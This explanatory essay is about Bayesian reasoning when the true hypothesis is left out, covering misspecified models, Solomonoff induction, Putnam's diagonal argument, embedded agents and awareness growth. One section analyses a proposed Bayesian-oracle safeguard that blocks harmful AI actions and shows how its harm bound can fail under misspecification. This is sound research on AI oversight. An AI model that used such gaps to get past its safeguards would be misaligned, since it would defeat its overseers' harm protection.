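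Suppose 99 lottery tickets in 100 pay nothing, and someone models the payouts with a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at its center. The closest such curve is centered on the median payout, which is zero. Because the curve is symmetric, its center is also its average, so the average payout under the model is also zero, however large the prize.

Suppose a bathroom scale reads 2 kg too high, with a random scatter of half a kilogram. After 100 weighings, someone who never considers that the scale may be off will be 95 percent sure that she knows her true weight, the hidden quantity, to within 0.1 kg, but her estimate will be about 2 kg too high. She will still forecast the next reading very well.

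A reasoner's hypotheses can also leave out the true cause. In a primary school, older children have bigger feet and read better. Suppose a reasoner considers only the hypotheses that big feet improve reading and that reading makes feet grow. It can predict a child's reading score from her shoe size quite well, but it is wrong about why the two are related, because neither hypothesis includes age.

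### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

Now suppose the coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads one time in three and that it lands heads two times in three, each with a prior of 1/2. They are equally far from the truth, so no single model is closest. Every head doubles the odds on the second hypothesis and every tail halves them. The log odds, in bits, are the number of heads minus the number of tails.

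With a fair coin, this difference is a random walk, which moves one step up or down with equal probability. Its typical distance from zero is the square root of the number of flips:

| Flips | Typical log odds, in either direction | Chance that one hypothesis has a posterior above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 bits | 48% |
| 10,000 | 100 bits | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 bits | 99.4% |

One hundred bits are odds of about 10^30 to 1, so after 10,000 flips the reasoner will very probably be almost certain of a false hypothesis. If the log odds favor one hypothesis by 100 bits, they have about a one-in-three chance of returning to zero within the next 10,000 flips and a 92 percent chance within the next million. This kind of random walk keeps returning to zero, so the reasoner will forever alternate between being almost certain of one hypothesis and almost certain of the other.

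The log-loss guarantee still holds, but it is weak. If 5,050 of the 10,000 flips land heads, the better hypothesis has a total loss of about 10,800 bits, and the reasoner loses at most one bit more than that. Someone who knew the coin was fair would lose 10,000 bits. The reasoner's first forecast is exactly right, because the average of 1/3 and 2/3 is 1/2. Updating then moves the forecasts toward 1/3 or 2/3, so for most of the run the reasoner gives one side a probability of about 2/3 even though it comes up about half the time.

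*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) calls this behavior the "fair-coin paradox" and connects it with the spuriously high probabilities that Bayesian methods can give to evolutionary trees. Even when one hypothesis is slightly less wrong and will eventually be favored, the worse one can often get strong support in a large sample if the two err in opposite directions. Suppose the coin is fair and the hypotheses are biases of 0.42 and 0.6. After 1,000 flips, the worse hypothesis, 0.6, still has about a 15 percent chance of a posterior above 0.99. Replacing it with 0.4, which is just as far from the truth but on the same side as 0.42, makes strong support for the worse hypothesis extremely rare, because the better one gains at the same average rate with about a ninth of the random fluctuation.

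### Betting against someone who controls the coin

In the LessWrong exchange, the defender of traditional research asked for no formal results and used a game to explain why updating fails. In each round, the bettor picks heads or tails, winning $2 for a correct pick and losing $1 for a wrong one. The bettor thinks the coin has a fixed bias and updates on every toss, but the other player chooses how the coin lands after seeing the bet.

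If the bettor gives the favored side a probability p, the expected gain is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1 dollars. Since p is always at least 1/2, the bettor expects to gain at least 50 cents each round and never sees a reason to quit, although quitting is always an option. But the coin lands against the bettor's favorite every time, so the bettor loses $1 in each round. If the bettor starts with all biases equally probable, these results make heads and tails alternate, and the posterior narrows around a bias of 1/2. Over 100 rounds, the bettor expects to win about $53 in total and loses $100.

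Adding the right hypothesis solves the problem quickly. Suppose the bettor had given a prior of 1/1,000 to the hypothesis that the opponent controls the coin and will make every bet lose. This hypothesis gives each result a probability of 1. The fixed-bias hypotheses together give the first nine results a probability of 1/1,260, so the odds in favor of control would be about 1.26 to 1 after nine rounds and about 3,900 to 1 after 20. The bettor would quit after eight rounds, having lost $8, because the probability of control is then 39 percent and the next bet is no longer worth making. Even if the bettor's only other hypothesis had been that the coin was fair, control would have become the more probable hypothesis after ten rounds, since 2^10 is 1,024.

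This is a good reason to give some probability to strange hypotheses, but not to abandon updating, which worked as soon as the hypothesis was available. The bettor also needed the right strange hypothesis. Someone who noticed the pattern and added "the coin alternates" would bet on the next alternation and lose that round too, because the opponent responds to the bet.

### Does a noise parameter help?

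The advocate of separation claimed that updating fails gracefully if the model has a noise parameter with a wide prior. This works in the example of the statistician who assumed a standard deviation of 1. If she treats the standard deviation as unknown and has a large sample, the posterior will concentrate near the real value, and her interval for the average will have the right width. This holds even if the measurements don't follow a normal curve, provided that they are independent and have a finite variance.

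A noise parameter doesn't help the person on the bathroom scale. She would correctly learn that the readings scatter by half a kilogram, but an error that is the same every time doesn't add to the scatter. A noise parameter makes no difference in the betting game either, because the coin's bias already acts somewhat like one, as the defender pointed out. The bettor concludes that the coin is fair, and a fair coin is the noisiest coin possible. At odds of 2 to 1, a fair coin is worth betting on, so concluding that there is a lot of noise keeps the bettor playing.

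The shape of the noise also matters, because a normal curve gives extreme values so little probability that a single one can move the closest model a long way. Statisticians have traditionally replaced the normal curve with heavier-tailed curves, such as Student's t. Jewson cites work on linear regression in which even those tails were not heavy enough to keep outliers from affecting the results.

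The advocate's claim therefore holds if the errors left over by the best hypothesis behave like independent noise of the kind the model describes, and if the decision depends only on how much noise there is. Otherwise, the posterior may not even settle on the closest model. Two studies show this, and both use models whose noise parameters have wide priors.

### When the posterior misses the closest model

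Grünwald and Langford (2004), in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed a problem in which a learner must predict a label, 0 or 1. The learner has an infinite list of classifiers, which are rules for predicting the label. To apply Bayes' rule, the learner assumes that the best classifier errs at the same unknown rate on every example.

One classifier on the list is good and errs on, say, 20 percent of examples. All the others are bad and err on 35 percent. The bad classifiers are always right on easy examples, but on the "hard" ones, which make up 70 percent of the total, they are no better than independent coin flips. The prior falls off slowly along the list, so the classifier in place k has a prior of very roughly 1/k.

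Suppose the learner has seen 10,000 examples, about 7,000 of them hard. A given bad classifier has a 1 in 2^7,000 chance of getting all the hard ones right by luck, so at least one of the first 2^7,000 or so bad classifiers has probably done it. That classifier loses about 7,000 bits because of its low prior. The good classifier has a much higher prior, but it has made about 2,000 errors. At an error rate of 20 percent, it loses about 0.72 bits per label, or 7,200 bits in total. The lucky classifier is ahead by about 200 bits, leaving aside smaller terms. More data will show that it is bad, but by then another one further down the list has a perfect record. The posterior therefore keeps moving from one lucky classifier to another and never settles on the good one.

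Grünwald and Langford proved that this continues at every large sample size, with a probability that approaches 1. In the worst case of this kind, the best classifier errs 20 percent of the time and the Bayesian learner nearly 36 percent. Even a prior very close to 1 for the best classifier does not prevent this, because the prior gives it an advantage of a fixed number of bits, while its disadvantage grows with the sample. The best classifier, combined with its true error rate, is also the closest model to the true distribution.

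The log-loss guarantee still holds here, and it limits how often the learner can be wrong. Each time the learner predicts the wrong label, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to its loss. Its total loss exceeds the good classifier's by at most a constant, so its long-run error rate cannot exceed the good classifier's loss per example. If the good classifier errs 5 percent of the time, this limit is 29 percent. If it errs 20 percent of the time, the limit is 72 percent, which is worse than guessing.

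The information needed to choose well was available. The paper describes another rule that uses the same prior and always approaches the best error rate. This rule scores each classifier by its observed error rate plus a penalty based on its prior, then picks the one with the lowest score. In our example, the lucky classifier would score about 0.49 and the good one about 0.22, so the rule would pick the good one.

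The construction is artificial. Grünwald and Langford acknowledge that it needs an extremely rich list of classifiers, since with a finite list the posterior would find the closest model. They also acknowledge that statisticians have mostly applied their method of turning classifiers into probabilities to classifiers with real-valued outputs, rather than to ones that output only 0 or 1.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behavior in a much more ordinary setting. (A shorter version appeared in *Bayesian Analysis* in 2017.) They fitted polynomials of degree up to 50 to a set of points. They modeled the noise as normal, with an unknown variance that was the same everywhere. To generate each point, they flipped a fair coin. After heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was noise around zero. After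 tails, the point was exactly (0, 0).

The right answer is a flat line at zero, which belongs to the simplest model on the list. That model had a substantial prior and is the closest to the truth. With 100 points, however, the average curve under the posterior was far from flat, even though the extra points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the right line. In the main experiments, which used independent random inputs instead of powers of x, the posterior moved to more and more complex models as the sample grew. Without the exact points, standard Bayesian updating did very well.

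The likely reason is that a mixture of curves can match the real pattern of the noise, while no single curve on the list can. If many wiggly curves all pass near the origin and spread apart elsewhere, their average forecast is confident at the origin and uncertain elsewhere. That gives the mixture a lower log loss than the flat line. Grünwald and van Ommen argue that these unusually good probability forecasts make the estimated curve bad. They say standard updating is fine for someone who cares only about log loss.

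They restored good performance by raising the likelihood to a power below 1, which slows updating. They also tested several standard alternatives to Bayesian model selection, including cross-validation, and found serious problems with those too. How often this happens with real data is unclear, and they say it needs further study. Still, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the advocate's claim, since the model had a noise parameter and the data departed from the model only mildly.

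### Using a Bayesian reasoner to prevent harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safeguard for AI systems whose guarantees depend on realizability. Before an AI agent acts, a separate Bayesian reasoner estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the safeguard blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The reasoner has many theories of the world and is uncertain which is true. Averaging their forecasts is risky, because the true theory may be in a minority that predicts harm. The safeguard therefore relies on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

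The first result assumes that observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. The safeguard multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, and selects the theory with the largest product. With enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the probability under the selected theory. The proof relies on the posterior of the true theory approaching 1, and it does not establish how much data is enough.

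An agent's own actions affect what it observes, so the paper also proves a result without that assumption. If the true theory has a prior of P, the probability that its posterior ever falls below δ × P is at most δ. For example, with a prior of 1/1,000 and δ of 5 percent, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the posterior never falls below 1/20,000. The safeguard can therefore rank the theories by posterior and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those above it. If α is less than δ × P, the true theory is kept at every step with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The highest probability of harm under any kept theory is then an upper limit on the true probability of harm.

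The paper tested these rules in a simulated game with ten possible actions. Rewards depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The reasoner started with equal priors on all 1,024 possible strings. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories. A 95 percent guarantee in this game requires an α below about 1/20,000, which makes the safeguard overcautious. The true string was always among the 1,024, so the experiment did not test what happens when the true hypothesis is missing.

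If the true theory has a prior of zero, no positive α is small enough and the second result gives no protection. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues remark that the posterior's convergence can carry over to the theories closest to the truth. But the argument would then limit the probability of harm under the closest theory, which may be very different from the true one. Suppose harm occurs once in 1,000 observations. A theory that puts it at one in a million, and is right about everything else, has a divergence of 0.0085 bits per observation. A theory that is right about harm but assigns a 56 percent probability to an unrelated event that happens half the time has a divergence of 0.0105 bits. The first theory is closer to the truth and would eventually get almost all the posterior, although it understates the probability of harm a thousandfold. If the data do not record harm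 at all, errors about it do not affect the divergence.

The paper acknowledges that a complete theory of the world would be too large for these calculations. It lists as an open problem whether one could derive similar limits from partial theories, much as a cautious person imagines how a plan could go wrong without modeling everything else. Such limits might not require a positive prior on a single model that is right about the whole world.

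## Hypothesis spaces meant to leave nothing out

Someone who considers only two biases for a coin will never discover a third. The obvious remedy is to consider every bias, and every other way a run of tosses could come about. If the list were long enough, nobody would have to add to it, and learning would consist entirely of updating. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed such a list, made up of computer programs.

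### The Solomonoff prior

If observations arrive as a sequence of 0s and 1s, any program that prints such a sequence is a hypothesis about what comes next. To give every program a prior probability, we take a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program, and choose each bit of its input by flipping a fair coin. The flips produce a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program has about a thousand times the prior probability of a 20-bit one. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, a program can use the flips that come after it as a source of randomness, so the hypotheses also include biased coins and other random processes.

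The *Solomonoff prior* gives a sequence x the total probability of the inputs that make the machine print it:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q)

The sum runs over the inputs q that make the output begin with x, with each input cut off as soon as x has been output. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the sequence x followed by a 1.

The log-loss bound now applies to every program at once. A 100-bit program has a prior of 2^−100, so the reasoner's total loss exceeds that program's by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence. If the program prints exactly the observed sequence, its loss is zero, so the reasoner loses at most 100 bits in total. The reasoner loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

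Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, separates two promises people find in this approach. The first is that the forecasts will converge to the true probabilities if the data come from any process a computer could simulate. This condition is an assumption about the world, and Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that nature was not, as far as he knew, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". The second is that the reasoner will do about as well as any method a statistician could program, whatever the world is like. Demski and Garrabrant prefer the second. Sterkenburg compares it to Reichenbach's defense of induction, which was that we cannot prove induction will succeed, but may be able to prove that it will if any method does.

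A reasoner that could use this prior would not need to generate hypotheses. Every theory precise enough for a computer to derive its predictions would be on the list from the start, including theories nobody has thought of.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published an argument against such a method a year earlier. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define, once and for all, how strongly any evidence confirms any hypothesis. In *‘Degree of confirmation’ and inductive logic* (1979), a reprint of the 1963 paper, Putnam claimed that no such definition could do what a reasonably good judge of evidence does without one.

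He asked for two things. The method should eventually catch on to any pattern that a computer could generate, and a computer should be able to carry out the method. No method can do both, for the following reason:

1. Take any computable predictor, meaning one whose forecast a program can calculate after any finite run of bits.
2. Calculate the probability it gives to the first bit being 1. If this is above 1/2, write 0. Otherwise, write 1.
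3. Show the predictor that bit, calculate its next forecast, and choose the next bit in the same way. Continue forever.
4. A program can follow these steps, so the resulting sequence is computable.
5. The predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never catches on.

The opponent who controlled the coin in the betting game followed this procedure. The bettor who starts with all biases equally probable gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses. That forecast rises above 1/2 after each head and returns to 1/2 after each tail, which is why the results alternated.

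Adding the missing pattern to the list produces a different predictor, which a different sequence defeats. That sequence is not very complicated, because the program that prints it consists of the predictor's own code and a few extra lines. Over the first million bits of the sequence, the predictor's total loss is at least a million bits, while this program, which was missing from its list, has zero loss.

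One of Putnam's examples of such a pattern is a law under which the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, so a good method need not be able to learn it, as reported in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018). This is a fair point about physics, because the diagonal argument proves that every computable learner misses some computable pattern, but not that nature ever produces that pattern. A learner is more likely to encounter a pattern it misses when the data come from someone who can predict the learner and wants it to fail.

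### Where Putnam thought hypotheses come from

Putnam believed scientists already had a method that met both of his conditions. As people propose hypotheses, scientists use the earliest one that is consistent with all the data so far. If someone proposes the true hypothesis, scientists will eventually adopt it and never give it up. The method depends on which hypotheses people actually propose, and Putnam thought this was an advantage because it gives theories a role that Carnap's formula left out.

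This is a version of the separation claim, with hypothesis generation outside the method and testing inside it. Sterkenburg, following an analysis by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, argues that the comparison with Carnap is unfair. No program can list all the computable hypotheses that make a definite prediction at every step, so a stream of proposals that included them all would not be computable. If we count the source of the proposals as part of the method, then Putnam's scientists, like everyone else, either do something no computer could do or will miss some pattern. If we do not count it, we should let a Bayesian receive proposals from outside too.

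Sterkenburg concludes that Bayesian updating and the testing of proposed hypotheses are both universal only in a weak sense. For any computable hypothesis, some computable Bayesian will learn it because it is on their list, and some computable tester will learn it because somebody proposes it. The diagonal argument therefore gives no reason to prefer testing to updating. It also applies to scientists together with their sources of ideas, if a computer could simulate the whole group. Putnam's defense works only if inventing hypotheses is something no computer could do, and Sterkenburg asks how we would ever know that.

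### What Solomonoff gives up

The Solomonoff prior can learn every computable pattern, which it could not do if a computer could calculate its forecasts. To find M(x) exactly, we would have to know which programs eventually print x, and we cannot always tell whether a program that is still running ever will. We can approximate M(x) by running more programs for longer and adding 2^−ℓ for each program of length ℓ that prints x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x). The mathematician Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's idea rigorous, treated this kind of approximation from below as a weaker form of computability.

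A forecast, however, is the ratio of two such totals. Both are still rising, so the ratio can move up or down, and we can't tell how far it has left to go. Sterkenburg uses a second diagonal argument to show that we cannot even approach the forecasts steadily from below. If we could, a program could write 1s until it found that the forecast for another 1 had passed 1/2. This would have to happen eventually, because the reasoner is supposed to learn every computable sequence, including an endless run of 1s. The program would then write a 0 and start again with 1s. The resulting sequence would be computable, but it would surprise the reasoner infinitely often, so the reasoner would fail to learn it.

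Anyone who needs a forecast by a deadline has to stop the calculation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the rule and the calculation together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule determines this, Sterkenburg sees little reason to say that the ideal is within reach.

The choice of universal machine causes a further difficulty. A program's length depends on the machine, and for any program there is a machine on which it is very short. If simulating my machine on yours takes 5,000 bits, a hypothesis that takes 100 bits on mine takes at most 5,100 on yours. That difference stops mattering in the long run, but it can matter a great deal over the amount of data anyone will ever have. Defenders can answer this worry by appealing to the long run, or answer the worry about computability by using an approximation. *A Dilemma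 for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), by the philosopher Sven Neth, argues that they can't do both, because no computable approximation behaves like the original in the long run.

Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's for some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time. Advice to approximate Solomonoff's method then amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather people thought hard about the assumptions built into their methods. De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, similarly concludes from Putnam and later authors that no Bayesian can include every possible truth from the start, even in theory.

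Approximation also makes hypothesis generation necessary again. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 strings of up to 100 bits, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 80 trillion years to try them all. A practical reasoner has to try some programs before others and will never reach most of them. Choosing which to try is a search for hypotheses, even if the prior formally covers them all.

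### A reasoner inside the world

*AIXI*, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, uses the Solomonoff prior to choose actions. It considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it is made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the environments it considers. Those environments therefore don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

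Demski and Garrabrant agree that a theory can be useful even if no computer could run it. They object that AIXI succeeds by being much larger than the world it has to learn about. A theory of how AIXI learns therefore leaves out the problem facing an *embedded agent*, one that is part of its world and too small to hold a full model of it.

The agent's beliefs may also change the facts they are about. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who has to draw the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and then deliberately build a different route. No map that shows a single definite route can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows. Putnam's program defeats the predictor in the same way.

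The two players of rock-paper-scissors who tried to foresee each other's moves were in the same position. Game theorists usually solve this game by supposing that each player picks each move with probability 1/3. Then neither can gain by switching, and both can know how the other plays. But this solution specifies what the players should believe without explaining how they could start out uncertain and learn it.

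*Reflective oracles* offer a way to explain that. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle can't answer questions about programs that consult it, but a reflective oracle can. When asked whether such a program will print 1 with a probability above some threshold, it answers yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

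That exception prevents contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always returned yes, the program would never print 1, and if it always returned no, the program would always print 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the threshold where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

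With such an oracle, an agent's hypothesis space can include worlds that contain other agents of the same kind, so each can give the others' actual behavior positive probability. But these agents need unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. No ordinary program could serve as the oracle, because a computable predictor could then use it to learn every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument rules out.

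*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to agents that predict themselves. AIXI treats its own actions as choices made from outside the world. The paper's agents instead have beliefs about whole universes that include them, and they predict their own actions along with everything else they observe. An agent's own actions can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

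This matters in the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. If an agent plays against an exact copy of itself and treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice, it will expect to do better by cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this kind settle into a stable pattern in which each does approximately the best it can according to its own beliefs, provided that the true universe is in their hypothesis space. They assume this condition for much of the work, then use reflective oracles to construct a hypothesis space that satisfies it and includes all computable universes. So a theory can consistently describe agents whose hypothesis spaces include the world they are in, but these agents are as far beyond real computers as AIXI is.

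*The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that the world will always be too big for the agent. Earlier work on this idea imposed a limit on the agent, such as a small memory, which left open whether a larger agent would escape the problem. Lewandowski and colleagues instead represent the agent as a simple machine, simulated along with its surroundings inside a universal computer. They prove that such an agent is limited whatever its capacity. It is in the same position as an agent that sees only part of a world with infinitely many possible states.

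On this view, an agent should not expect to settle on a final model, so the proposed measure of success is how well it keeps learning to make new predictions. On an artificial problem built around this measure, ordinary deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while networks whose layers perform only linear operations did better as they grew larger. One artificial problem can't establish how learners behave in general, but the theoretical result alone shows that making an embedded learner bigger will not make it large enough to contain its world.

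### Spaces that fill in as needed

Statisticians have a more practical way to work with an infinite hypothesis space, called *Bayesian nonparametrics*, in which the number of parameters can grow with the data. A naturalist could use it to sort bird sightings into species without deciding in advance how many species there are. A standard prior for this kind of sorting is the *Chinese restaurant process*, named after an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables. Customers (the sightings) arrive one at a time and sit at tables (the species). If n customers are already seated, the next one joins a table of m people with probability m/(n + α) and sits at an empty table with probability α/(n + α). The number α is the *concentration*, and a higher value tends to produce more occupied tables.

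In the naturalist's case, customers are sightings and tables are species. With a concentration of 1, her tenth sighting is of a new species with probability 1/10. The expected number of species after n sightings is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, or about 2.9 after ten sightings and 7.5 after a thousand.

Suppose her first nine sightings were six birds of one species and three of another. Before she sees the tenth bird, it has a probability of 0.6 of belonging to the first species, 0.3 of belonging to the second and 0.1 of belonging to a new one. The tenth bird has a red wing. If a red wing has a probability of 0.001 in either known species and 0.05 in a new one, averaged over what a new species might look like, the posterior probability of a new species is 0.005/0.0059, or about 85 percent, and her computer starts a record for a third species.

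This is also ordinary Bayesian updating, although it looks like hypothesis generation. Before the first sighting, the prior gave a positive probability to each of the 115,975 ways to sort ten birds into groups. The grouping that put all ten birds in one species had a prior probability of 1/10, and the one that put each bird in a different species had a prior probability of 1 in 3,628,800. Seeing the red wing only moved probability from some of these groupings to others. The computer had no file for the third species before then because no file was necessary yet.

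Even this infinite space leaves out some possibilities. The naturalist has to say in advance what a species can look like. Suppose she assumes that wing lengths within a species follow a single bell curve. If the males of one species are much larger than the females, enough data will lead her to count it as two species. The process also assumes that the order of the sightings makes no difference, so she can't use it to learn that one species only arrives in spring. She could add these possibilities to a richer model, but she would have to think of them first.

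### Latent and explicit hypothesis spaces

The cognitive scientist Amy Perfors, in *Bayesian Models of Cognition* (2012), distinguished between two meanings of "hypothesis space". The *latent* hypothesis space is everything a system could in principle represent, and it is what the mathematics of the prior describes. The *explicit* hypothesis space is what the system is actually considering, and this is where a search takes place. The third species was already in the latent space of the naturalist's program, and the red wing brought it into the explicit one.

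The distinction helps with an old argument by the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and later work that nobody can acquire a fundamentally new concept by testing hypotheses. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept by testing hypotheses, a learner has to confirm a hypothesis about what the concept applies to.
2. To frame that hypothesis, the learner needs the concept itself, or other concepts that together amount to it.
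3. So the learner could already think with the concept before the test began.

A child who learns the word "sibling" might test the hypothesis that it means "brother or sister". To test it, she must already be able to think of someone as a brother or sister, so she is learning a word for a thought she could already have. Fodor also applied the argument to logic. A learner who can combine thoughts only with "and", "or" and "not" cannot form a hypothesis about what "every" means when it applies to an unlimited number of things, so testing hypotheses will not give that learner a more powerful logic. Fodor concluded that our basic concepts must be innate.

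One reply is that being able to form a thought is very different from having formed it. Suppose a child can recognize ten features that an object may or may not have. These features distinguish 1,024 types of object, and there are 2^1,024 (about 10^308) ways to divide the types into those that fall under a concept and those that don't. All of these concepts are in her latent space, but she will consider hardly any of them in her lifetime, and it would be odd to say that she already has the rest. Fodor's argument shows that hypothesis testing can't enlarge the latent space, but most of what we ordinarily call learning a concept could be a change in the explicit space.

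Other critics reject the first premise, arguing that people may acquire concepts without testing hypotheses. The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" before they know what most of the words mean, and that the words serve as placeholders until the children attach meanings to them. A defender of Fodor can answer that a child who guesses that each word stands for one more than the last must already be able to think "one more". The two sides still dispute whether that step is a guess the child could have framed beforehand. Fodor allowed that experience might cause someone to have a new concept without any reasoning, though he did not count this as learning.

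With that concession, the argument fits the separation claim quite well. Testing requires a hypothesis, so something other than testing must supply it. Whether that process counts as learning depends partly on how "learning" is defined.

For a fixed machine, a "new" hypothesis is only a newly considered one, because the latent space was defined as everything the machine could represent. The space can grow if the machine changes, for example when a brain matures or someone adds memory to a computer. A person who learns to write calculations down can also work with hypotheses that were too long to hold in her head.

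The latent space of any universal computer with unlimited memory includes every computable hypothesis. If we idealize people in the same way, general relativity was in everyone's latent space in 1905, including Einstein's. That doesn't explain why he took until 1915 to find it, or why he found it and others did not. The advocate of separation on LessWrong who said that people "realize" hypotheses on the fly was talking about the explicit space, so enlarging the latent space doesn't resolve the objection.

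Even so, the naturalist has an advantage that most people with a new idea lack. Before the tenth bird appeared, her prior already assigned a probability of 1/10 to a new species and included a rule for how probable a red wing would be if the species was new. In 1905 no physicist had a formula for the probability that someone would propose a better theory of gravity, or for what such a theory would predict.

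## How to give a probability to a hypothesis thought of midway

When Einstein presented his new theory of gravity in 1915, other physicists had to decide how strongly to believe it. Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior, but they had no prior for a theory they had never thought of. Philosophers call it *awareness growth* when someone starts to consider a possibility they had not thought of before, which happens to everyone, usually over smaller matters.

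In an example from Aronowitz, someone wonders whether her roommate has been shopping and thinks it about as likely as not. Then she sees pears in the fridge. She updates in the ordinary way, dropping every possibility in which there are no pears and rescaling the rest so that they add up to 1. This raises her *credence* (her degree of belief) that the roommate shopped to about 0.8. She then notices that the pears have leaves and no stickers, and realizes that her friend Nina, who grows pears, may have visited. Ordinary updating could not have introduced this possibility, because it only drops or rescales possibilities she was already considering.

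Aronowitz finds two problems with thinking of a new hypothesis midway. The *accommodation problem* is how to divide one's credence once the new hypothesis is added. The *learning problem* is whether thinking of it was a kind of learning, which a person can do well or badly.

A new possibility can also arise in different ways. If the woman at the fridge starts to distinguish pears from a shop and pears from a farm, she has split a possibility she already had. Steele and Stefánsson call this *refinement* in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. If she adds "Nina came" to a list of only "my roommate shopped" and "nobody shopped", that is *expansion*. The possibilities produced by refinement can share the credence of the old one, but it isn't obvious where the credence for a possibility added by expansion should come from.

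The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book shaped Bayesian decision theory, described a person who plans for every eventuality at once and never has to think of anything new. He knew that nobody can do this, so he recommended applying his theory to "small worlds", simplified problems with a complete list of possibilities. He admitted that he had no general rule for choosing them. Aronowitz's problems arise when someone has to move from one small world to another partway through an inquiry.

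### Leaving room for something else

One answer is to reserve some credence for a *catch-all hypothesis*, the hypothesis that none of the named ones is true. Anyone who does this can treat an expansion as a refinement, because the new hypothesis was already part of the catch-all. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, traces the term to a 1970 work by the philosopher Abner Shimony.

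In an example with invented numbers, the doctor with the feverish patient at first gives influenza a probability of 0.6, malaria 0.2 and the catch-all 0.2. She then learns that the fever has climbed a little every day for a week. This evidence, E, has a probability of 0.1 if the patient has influenza and 0.2 if he has malaria. Neither fits well, so she looks for another explanation and thinks of typhoid, which would give E a probability of 0.9. She judges that, before she learned E, typhoid deserved 0.02 of the 0.2 she had given the catch-all.

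| | Prior | Probability of E | Prior × probability of E | Share among the named three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.51 |
| Malaria | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.34 |
| Typhoid | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.15 |
| Something else | 0.18 | unknown | unknown | – |

The 0.51 in the last column is the probability of influenza given that the patient has one of the three named illnesses. To find the probability that he has influenza without assuming this, we would have to divide 0.060 by the total probability of E, which includes 0.18 times the unknown probability of such a fever under some illness the doctor has not thought of. The probability of influenza falls from 0.51 if that unknown number is 0 to 0.20 if it is 1, in which case the catch-all has a probability of 0.60.

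The 0.02 is also open to question. If the doctor had given typhoid 0.002, its share among the three would be 2 percent, and if she had given it 0.1, 47 percent. She may be able to look up how common typhoid is among patients like hers. Otherwise she has to guess what she would have thought before she heard about the fever, when she already knows which diagnosis the fever favors.

In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher of science John Earman objects to the catch-all partly because each new theory takes its prior from what the earlier ones left, so later theories start with less and less. If every new theory takes half of what remains of 0.2, the first gets 0.1 and the tenth about 0.0002. Strong evidence could still make the tenth probable, but its prior is that low only because somebody thought of it late. The doctor avoids this by asking what prior typhoid should have had at the start,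 not how much of the catch-all's probability is left. Even so, all the illnesses she thinks of later have to share the original 0.2, unless she revises that too.

Earman also considered the narrower claim that Bayesian updating applies only to "normal science", Thomas Kuhn's term for the long periods between occasional revolutions when researchers work within an accepted framework. He objected that if drawing on the catch-all counts as a revolution, "such revolutions occur with monotonous frequency", which would leave Bayesians with almost nothing to describe.

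### Probabilities that are relative to a list

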